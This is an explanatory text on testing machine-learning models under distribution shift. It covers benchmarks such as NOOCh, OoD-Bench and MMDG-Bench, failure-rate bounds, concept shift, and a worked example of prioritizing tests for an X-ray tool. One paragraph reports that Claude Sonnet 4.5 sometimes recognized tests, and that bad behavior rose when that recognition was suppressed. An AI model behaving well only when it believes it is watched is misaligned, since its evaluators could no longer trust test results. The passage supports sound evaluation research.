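Van Breugel and colleagues mainly aim to improve accuracy estimates for small groups. A standard dataset about adults' incomes includes so few older Black people that an estimate from their real records alone is unreliable. A generator can make the estimate steadier by applying patterns learned from everyone else to this group. If the group differs from everyone else in a way its few records don't reveal, the estimate will be steady but wrong. The researchers train several generators and use the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty, but generators trained on the same records can make the same mistake. The method also doesn't cover concept shift.

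### Searching existing data for unusual contexts

Large archives already contain some rare conditions, and labels can help researchers find them. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) describes a general procedure in which researchers take extra information about each example, choose a rule that marks some examples as out of context, and test models on those examples. *ControlledShifts* follows much the same procedure with driving scenes.

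Madras and Zemel applied two such rules to COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that people have captioned and marked with the outlines and names of objects. In each task of the resulting benchmark, NOOCh, a model must decide whether a picture contains a certain object, such as a cow.

One rule looks at the surrounding objects. For an object Y, a possible cue C gets the score

A(C, Y) = E[Area(C) − Area(Y) | Y is present],

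where an absent cue has an area of zero. A high score means that the cue usually accompanies the object and takes up more of the picture, as grass does with cows. A picture is a hard positive if the object is there without any of its strong cues, and a hard negative if a strong cue is there without the object. The other rule uses the captions. A program measures how similar a picture's captions are to those of typical pictures with the object, and marks pictures where the object appears in an unlikely scene or is missing from a likely one.

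The rules often classify the same photograph differently. A photograph of cows on pavement is out of context by the first rule, because there is no grass, but not by the second, because the picture is plainly about cows. A photograph of a giraffe with cows behind it in a grassy field is out of context only by the second rule.

The choice of rule also changed how useful a remedy appeared. Madras and Zemel compared standard training with Group DRO, which focuses on the worst-performing group. They defined the groups by the label and the strongest cue. The table shows average AUC on the out-of-context examples, with Waterbirds for comparison.

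| Test | Standard training | Group DRO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.691 | 0.929 | 0.238 |
| NOOCh, surrounding objects | 0.865 | 0.911 | 0.046 |
| NOOCh, captions | 0.826 | 0.849 | 0.023 |

Group DRO helped most where its groups matched the test exactly, and least where the test defined context differently. A developer who tested Group DRO only on Waterbirds would expect far too much from it. The researchers also selected the 12 NOOCh tasks from 171 candidates by difficulty under the surrounding-objects rule, so the scores don't describe all 171.

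This kind of search takes little effort once the labels exist, and it uses real pictures. But it can find only contexts that the archive contains and the labels describe. Madras and Zemel accept that people will always have to find some cases by looking at pictures.

### Sampling real use

Developers can also collect conditions from real use by running a pilot trial, monitoring the system after launch, or building tests from recorded requests. This yields conditions that nobody had thought of, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. But volunteers in a pilot may differ from later users, and people for whom a system works badly may stop using it and disappear from the records. The records also often lack the right answers, so someone has to supply them before a tester can measure accuracy.

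The EU AI Act covers some of these trials as testing in real-world conditions, which it defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. The testing is meant to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. If it meets certain conditions, it doesn't count as putting the system on the market or into service. Because the testing is temporary, it may miss conditions that come with a particular season or a new version of some equipment. It may also include little misuse, since it tests the system for its intended purpose.

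Tests built from real requests have become more important for language models because some models can recognize an artificial test. In its September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described cases where the model said it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed internal activity linked to recognizing tests, some kinds of bad behavior became more common, and Anthropic concluded that its tests should be more realistic. If a model behaves well only when a request looks like a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, even if the test covers the right topics. In December 2025, OpenAI described one remedy that removes identifying details from past conversations and has a new model write the next reply. Replaying old requests is harder when the model has to act on files or websites that have since changed.

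How much can a trial without failures establish? If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A service with a million requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day.

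The limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the sample. If 20 of the 1,000 trials took place at night, the limit for night is about 14%, and if none took place in snow, the trials set no limit for snow. The trials also have to be independent. A thousand video frames from ten drives may provide little more information than ten independent trials, for which the limit is 26%.

### Forecasting rare behavior

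A language model's answers vary from one try to the next, so a request that failed to produce harmful instructions once might produce them on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behavior. They can measure it by sampling many answers or, if the behavior is one particular answer, by computing that answer's probability directly from the model. These probabilities give more information from a small sample than a count of failures does.

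They then estimate how high the largest of these probabilities will be in a bigger sample. Let Q(n) be the value that one request in n exceeds. In many of their tests, the highest values roughly followed

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

with constants C and k that they fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the small sample. As an invented example, suppose that −ln Q(n) halves whenever n grows tenfold:

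| Number of requests, n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

A tester with 1,000 requests would probably see no failure, yet the trend predicts that 100,000 requests will include one that causes a failure about once in seven tries. Even if each of the 100,000 requests had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%.

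Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using computer-written requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all their sample sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities.

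The tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, while widely used models receive billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large samples from the same distribution. They warn that attackers may adapt their requests to the model and that users may find new uses for it. A forecast from last month's traffic would not cover a new attack method that spreads next month or a use that becomes popular only after launch.

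## Choosing which shifts to test first

A developer may list twenty possible shifts but have the labels and time to test only three. The choice depends on how likely each shift is to occur in use, how much harm an error would do, how strongly the shift changes a suspected shortcut, and how well existing tests already cover it.

These grounds often conflict. In an invented example, a hospital plans to use a tool that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Staff use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move, and the developers suspect that the tool treats the look of a portable scanner's images as a sign of disease. They consider four shifts:

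| Shift | Likelihood in use | Harm from a missed case | Change to the scanner shortcut | Existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New main scanner | Certain, next year | Moderate | Moderate | The maker tried several scanners |
| Use in the outpatient clinic | Possible | Lower, since patients are less ill | Strong, since the clinic has no portable scanners | None |
| Children's X-rays | Rare, by mistake | High | Slight | None |
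| Winter flu season | Certain, every year | Moderate | Slight | Records from two winters |

The new scanner ranks high because it is likely to arrive, the children's X-rays because errors on them could do harm, and the clinic because it affects the shortcut. The flu season is as certain to come as the new scanner, but old records already cover it.

The hospital can combine likelihood and harm by multiplying them. Suppose the tool misses an extra 1% of the 1,000 pneumonia patients who pass through the new scanner each year, which is 10 cases, and an extra 30% of the 30 children with pneumonia who are X-rayed by mistake, which is 9. The hospital would then test the scanner first, unless a missed case is worse in a child. The tests are meant to measure the 1% and the 30%, so the developers have to estimate these figures beforehand. The suspected shortcut helps them do this, and the existing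 tests show how uncertain the estimates are.

The purpose of testing matters too. Someone looking for shortcuts would start with the clinic, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool would give more weight to likelihood and harm. Some shifts don't need a test. If the software can read a patient's age, rejecting children's X-rays may take less work than measuring how badly the tool does on them.

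### Diversity shift and correlation shift

A new clinic can defeat a shortcut in two ways. Its images may lack the feature the tool relies on, or they may have the feature but with a different link to the disease. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call the first kind of change diversity shift and the second correlation shift. Let p be the training distribution, q the test distribution, and z the value of features that don't determine the label, such as the background. Then

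D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

S contains the values of z that occur in only one of the two distributions, and T contains those that occur in both. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution. Both measures run from 0 to 1. They rely on the assumptions that each label is equally common in training and test, and that the features that do determine the label work the same way in both.

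In the example of cows and camels, half the training pictures showed grass and half showed sand, with cows in 95% of the grass pictures and 5% of the sand pictures. Suppose the test set has 40% grass, 40% sand and 20% snow, with cows in half of the pictures on each background. Snow does not appear in the training pictures, so the diversity shift is ½ · 0.20 = 0.10. Grass and sand each contribute ½ · √(0.5 · 0.4) · 0.9, so the correlation shift is about 0.40.

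For real images, nobody has a list of all the features in z. Ye and colleagues therefore train a network to predict, given an image and its label, whether the example comes from the training or the test data. As z, they use the network's internal representation of each image, which consists of eight numbers.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (hospitals) | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
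| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
| PACS (photographs and art) | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| NICO (animals and vehicles in different settings) | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| CelebA (hair color, linked to gender) | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.01 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

Most datasets show almost entirely one kind of shift, either diversity shift or correlation shift. The splits by hospital and camera show diversity shift. In NICO, CelebA and Colored MNIST, researchers deliberately arranged the examples so that a correlation would change.

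The estimated sizes of the shifts are less reliable than their division into kinds. The estimate for Camelyon17 exceeds the maximum of 1 and has a very large margin of error. With other networks, individual estimates for PACS ranged from 0.49 to 2.68. ImageNetV2's correlation shift looks too high for a dataset built by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure. It has only ten pictures per class, so much of the estimate may be noise.

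A dataset with a correlation shift of zero can still expose a shortcut. If the network can tell two cameras apart perfectly, their images have no values of z in common, and the whole difference counts as diversity shift. A model may still have learned to associate a certain clearing with deer, which doesn't help it at a camera that overlooks a river.

Ye and colleagues advise testing remedies under both diversity shift and correlation shift because the rankings differ. Of the 15 special training methods they compared with standard training, the three that beat it under diversity shift did worse than it under correlation shift. Two others, VREx and Group DRO, did the reverse. That second result is weak because their lead came from Colored MNIST, and they did about as well as standard training on CelebA and NICO.

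Researchers still distinguish diversity shift from correlation shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift, and attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable that influences both the label and some features.

### When the right answer changes

Both measures assume that the rule connecting the intended features to the label stays the same. Liu, Wang and colleagues found in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023) that this assumption often fails for tabular data. They tested 22 methods in over 86,000 configurations on five datasets, three from the US census and two about traffic. They used the decomposition by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky to split each drop in accuracy into a part due to changes in P(X) and a part due to changes in P(Y|X), known as concept shift.

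Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of training and test sets. In 87% of those pairs, concept shift accounted for more than half of the drop. The table shows some of the examples Liu and colleagues selected. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in test accuracy explained by a linear fit on training-domain accuracy.

| Data | Shift | Drop in accuracy | Share due to concept shift | R² |
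|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

The linear correlation between models' accuracy on the original data and on the shifted data, known as "accuracy on the line", was clearest where changes in the input distribution, P(X), caused most of the performance drop. The researchers created the last shift themselves because changes in P(X) were prominent in only one of the natural shifts they studied.

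The researchers suspect that missing information is the main cause of concept shift. Two people with the same age, education and job may earn different amounts in California and Puerto Rico for reasons that aren't in the records. When the researchers added how well each person spoke English, the drop fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. The original model had probably used other columns as stand-ins for language, which worked in California. That is much like a shortcut, but the researchers repaired it by adding a column rather than changing the training method.

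Many tests change an input without changing its correct label, for example by blurring a photograph or replacing its background. These tests can't show how a model performs when the same input needs a different answer. Testing that requires newly labeled examples from where the model will be used. Liu and colleagues found that even a small labeled sample from there helped a lot.

Existing tests covered this kind of shift poorly. Liu and colleagues measured how much worse a transferred model does than the best model for the new data:

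relative regret = E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_P(X))] / min_f E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))] − 1.

Relative regret is the percentage by which the error rate of a model trained on the original data exceeds that of the best model for the new distribution. If their error rates on the new distribution are 30% and 20%, the relative regret is 50%. It was small on five popular tests that use the largest demographic group for training and the smallest for testing, which suggests that P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given the inputs, hardly changed between the groups.

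The five datasets can't show how common concept shift is elsewhere. Liu and colleagues expect it to be rarer for images and text, where the input usually contains most of the information needed to choose the label. Concept shift could still affect the X-ray tool if the clinic and the hospital diagnose pneumonia by different criteria.

### Whether one test can stand for another

The order of testing matters because a model that is robust to one shift may not be robust to others. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compared 19 methods under three shifts, training more than 85,000 models. It describes each picture by attributes, such as the shape and color of an object. The three shifts are spurious correlations between attributes; low-data drift, in which some attribute values, such as red, are rare in training; and unseen data shift, in which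 some values are absent from training. The test set contains every combination of attributes equally often.

Pretraining and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) often helped a lot. But the best method varied by dataset and shift, and Wiles and colleagues found no easy way to predict it.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reports a sharper disagreement between benchmarks, based on published results for methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious correlations. The best method on Waterbirds, DFR, was second worst on NICO++, a larger relative of NICO, and scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated across methods. In the researchers' own evaluation, however, LISA came first on Waterbirds, so the general disagreement is better established than the exact ranks.

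#### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues argue that some benchmarks disagree because they are poor tests of spurious correlations. They set three requirements:

- **Failure of standard training.** A model with standard training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- **Power to separate methods.** Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity.** A benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

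The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. They use

K = log [ P(Y_WG | X_WG, M_RW) / P(Y_WG | X_WG, M_ERM) ],

where X_WG and Y_WG are the inputs and labels of the worst test group. M_ERM is a model with standard training, and M_RW is the same kind of model trained with extra weight on small groups, which discourages it from using the correlation. If M_RW gives the right label of a picture a probability of 0.8 and M_ERM gives it 0.4, that picture's ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. A high K means that the spurious correlation makes the task much harder. Unlike a simple count of how often label and attribute occur together, K also depends on how easily the model can learn each of them.

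Both spreads in the table are standard deviations in percentage points. A benchmark's validity figure is higher when its agreement with other benchmarks falls faster as the difference between their K values grows.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Convergent validity | Passed all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | Yes |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | Yes |
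| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | Yes |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 | Yes |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 | Yes |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | No, failed all three |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | No, failed the third |

NICO++ also passed, with a K of −0.47. NICO++ and Waterbirds can therefore both be valid and still give different results, because the spurious correlation matters much more in Waterbirds.

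The pass marks are partly a matter of judgment. MetaShift and ImageNetBG, for example, differ only slightly in the spread between methods. MultiNLI's failure is also uncertain, because Bell and colleagues compared it mostly with benchmarks that contain images, and they note that K values from image models and language models aren't comparable.

#### Using the most similar benchmark

They advise developers to compute K for their own data, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best there. In a trial on eight datasets, this gave the best result, or tied for it, on five. By the published figures, it beat Group DRO, the best method on average over all benchmarks, by a mean of only 0.3 points. ReSample, the best method on average over the valid benchmarks, beat Group DRO by 0.8 points when used on every dataset. That comparison probably favors ReSample a little,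 because the average used to choose it seems to include most of the datasets in the trial.

Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, was a fairer test because it was not one of the original benchmarks. Its closest match was NICO++. The method chosen on that basis scored 59.25% on the worst region, compared with 58.65% for Group DRO and 58.81% for ReSample. These differences are too small to support a firm conclusion.

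Dollar Street's K was low, so Bell and colleagues doubt that spurious correlations are the main reason for its regional gaps. But K covers only the attribute that defines the groups, which here is region. A classifier could recognize toothbrushes by the sink beside them, and K could miss that shortcut.

### Evidence that robustness carries over

By contrast, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* found that a method that helped with one of the three shifts Wiles and colleagues had defined tended to help with the others. The researchers tested 26 methods on these shifts, alone and in combination, using 168 pairs of training and test sets and over 100,000 models.

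Combined shifts usually lowered accuracy more than single ones. Real shifts often occur together, as in FMoW, where accuracy fell sharply only when region and year both changed. Spurious correlations were the exception, because adding another shift to them hardly lowered accuracy further. A spurious correlation alone lowered accuracy more than the other two shifts combined.

That result suggests testing for spurious correlations first, but the correlations in the experiment were extreme. Only 1% of the training examples contradicted them, so accuracy may already have been too low for a second shift to make much difference. The comparison also relied mainly on two datasets, one of simple drawn shapes and one of celebrity photographs.

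Differences in study design probably explain much of the conflict with Bell and colleagues. In 165 of the 168 pairs, the researchers created the shifts by sampling five datasets in different ways, so every shift involved the same tasks and kinds of pictures. Waterbirds and NICO++ differ in their pictures, classes and groups as well as their shifts. The 2025 study also measured average accuracy on balanced test sets, while Bell and colleagues used accuracy on the worst group.

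The methods differed too. The 2025 study included several kinds of augmentation, which raised accuracy even when there was no shift. A method that makes a classifier better in general will seem to help with every shift. Subtracting each method's gain on unshifted data, much as effective robustness does, would show whether the remaining gains are still correlated across shifts.

Design can't fully explain the difference, because Wiles and colleagues used nearly the same three shifts and balanced tests, yet stressed how inconsistent the results were. The two conclusions are compatible if some methods usually beat standard training but the best method varies.

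In the 2025 study, robustness carried over from arranged shifts to natural ones only when the network had been pretrained on ImageNet. Without pretraining, augmentation raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-18, a small image network, from 62.4% to between 69.0% and 71.5%, depending on the type, on the five datasets with arranged shifts. On iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17, which have natural shifts, the same types lowered it from 53.9% to between 48.8% and 52.2%. With pretraining, three of the four types helped on both groups of datasets.

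### Newer methods and models

The 2025 study also tested seven general-purpose models without training them on the tasks. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about pictures, had the highest average accuracy on the arranged datasets (88.2%) and the lowest on the three real ones (24.0%). OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82.6% and 45.2%. Rewording the prompt alone changed LLaVA's accuracy on the drawn shapes from 49.0% to 86.4%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but LLaVA's fall from first to last is a good reason not to choose a model by its results on simple arranged shifts.

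MMDG-Bench is a benchmark for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Dong, Li and colleagues used it in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) to compare standard training with eight newer methods. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks, which involved recognizing actions, diagnosing motor faults and judging sentiment. The table gives average accuracy for some of the methods on domains absent from training, except in the last row, where the model was trained on data from the test domain.

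| Method | Actions in kitchens (video and sound) | Motor faults | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.8% | 69.9% | 65.6% |
| MBCD | 64.9% | 69.1% | 62.3% |
| GMP | 62.6% | 77.5% | 62.4% |
| MOOSA | 63.8% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Trained on the test domain | 71.1% | 99.9% | 75.2% |

MBCD came first on the kitchen videos and last on the motors, while GMP rose from the middle to second place. Dong and colleagues conclude that no method wins consistently and that the gains over standard training are small. But three of the eight methods, including MOOSA, had higher average accuracy than standard training in all ten combinations of dataset and input that they compared this way. This fits the idea that some benefits carry over even though the best method changes. All the methods lost a lot of accuracy when an input was corrupted or missing, so those tests were still needed even when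 a method scored well in a new domain.

MMDG-Bench covers new training methods, but its networks are mostly older designs such as ResNet-18 and BERT. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers nine newer models pretrained to make predictions from tables. All nine did worse under shifts in three real datasets, with losses from 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the type of shift. Models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on shifted data. Liu and colleagues found this link weak under strong concept shift, so it may depend on which shifts researchers choose.

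### Choosing tests that differ from each other

Theory gives another reason to vary the tests. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study how much data a learner needs to separate stable features from spurious ones when it has examples from several environments, such as hospitals. In one simplified setting, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

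k(d − k) / (|E| · γ²),

where d is the number of feature dimensions, k is the number of stable ones, |E| is the number of environments, and γ measures how much the spurious features differ between them. Because γ is squared, four environments with γ = 2 are worth as much as sixteen with γ = 1. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough.

The environments also have to differ in the features a shortcut might use. Testing at ten hospitals with different scanners may not reveal a shortcut based on side markers if the hospitals all use the same markers. The formula concerns training data and assumes normally distributed features, but the same reasoning applies to tests.

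For the X-ray tool, the developers would therefore probably learn more from three different tests than from trials on three new scanners. They could start with images they already have, comparing the tool's results on portable and fixed scanners separately for patients with and without pneumonia. They could then test it on a small set of newly labeled X-rays from the clinic, which has no portable scanners and where doctors may diagnose differently. The third test could use the new main scanner, unless the maker's results already cover that model.
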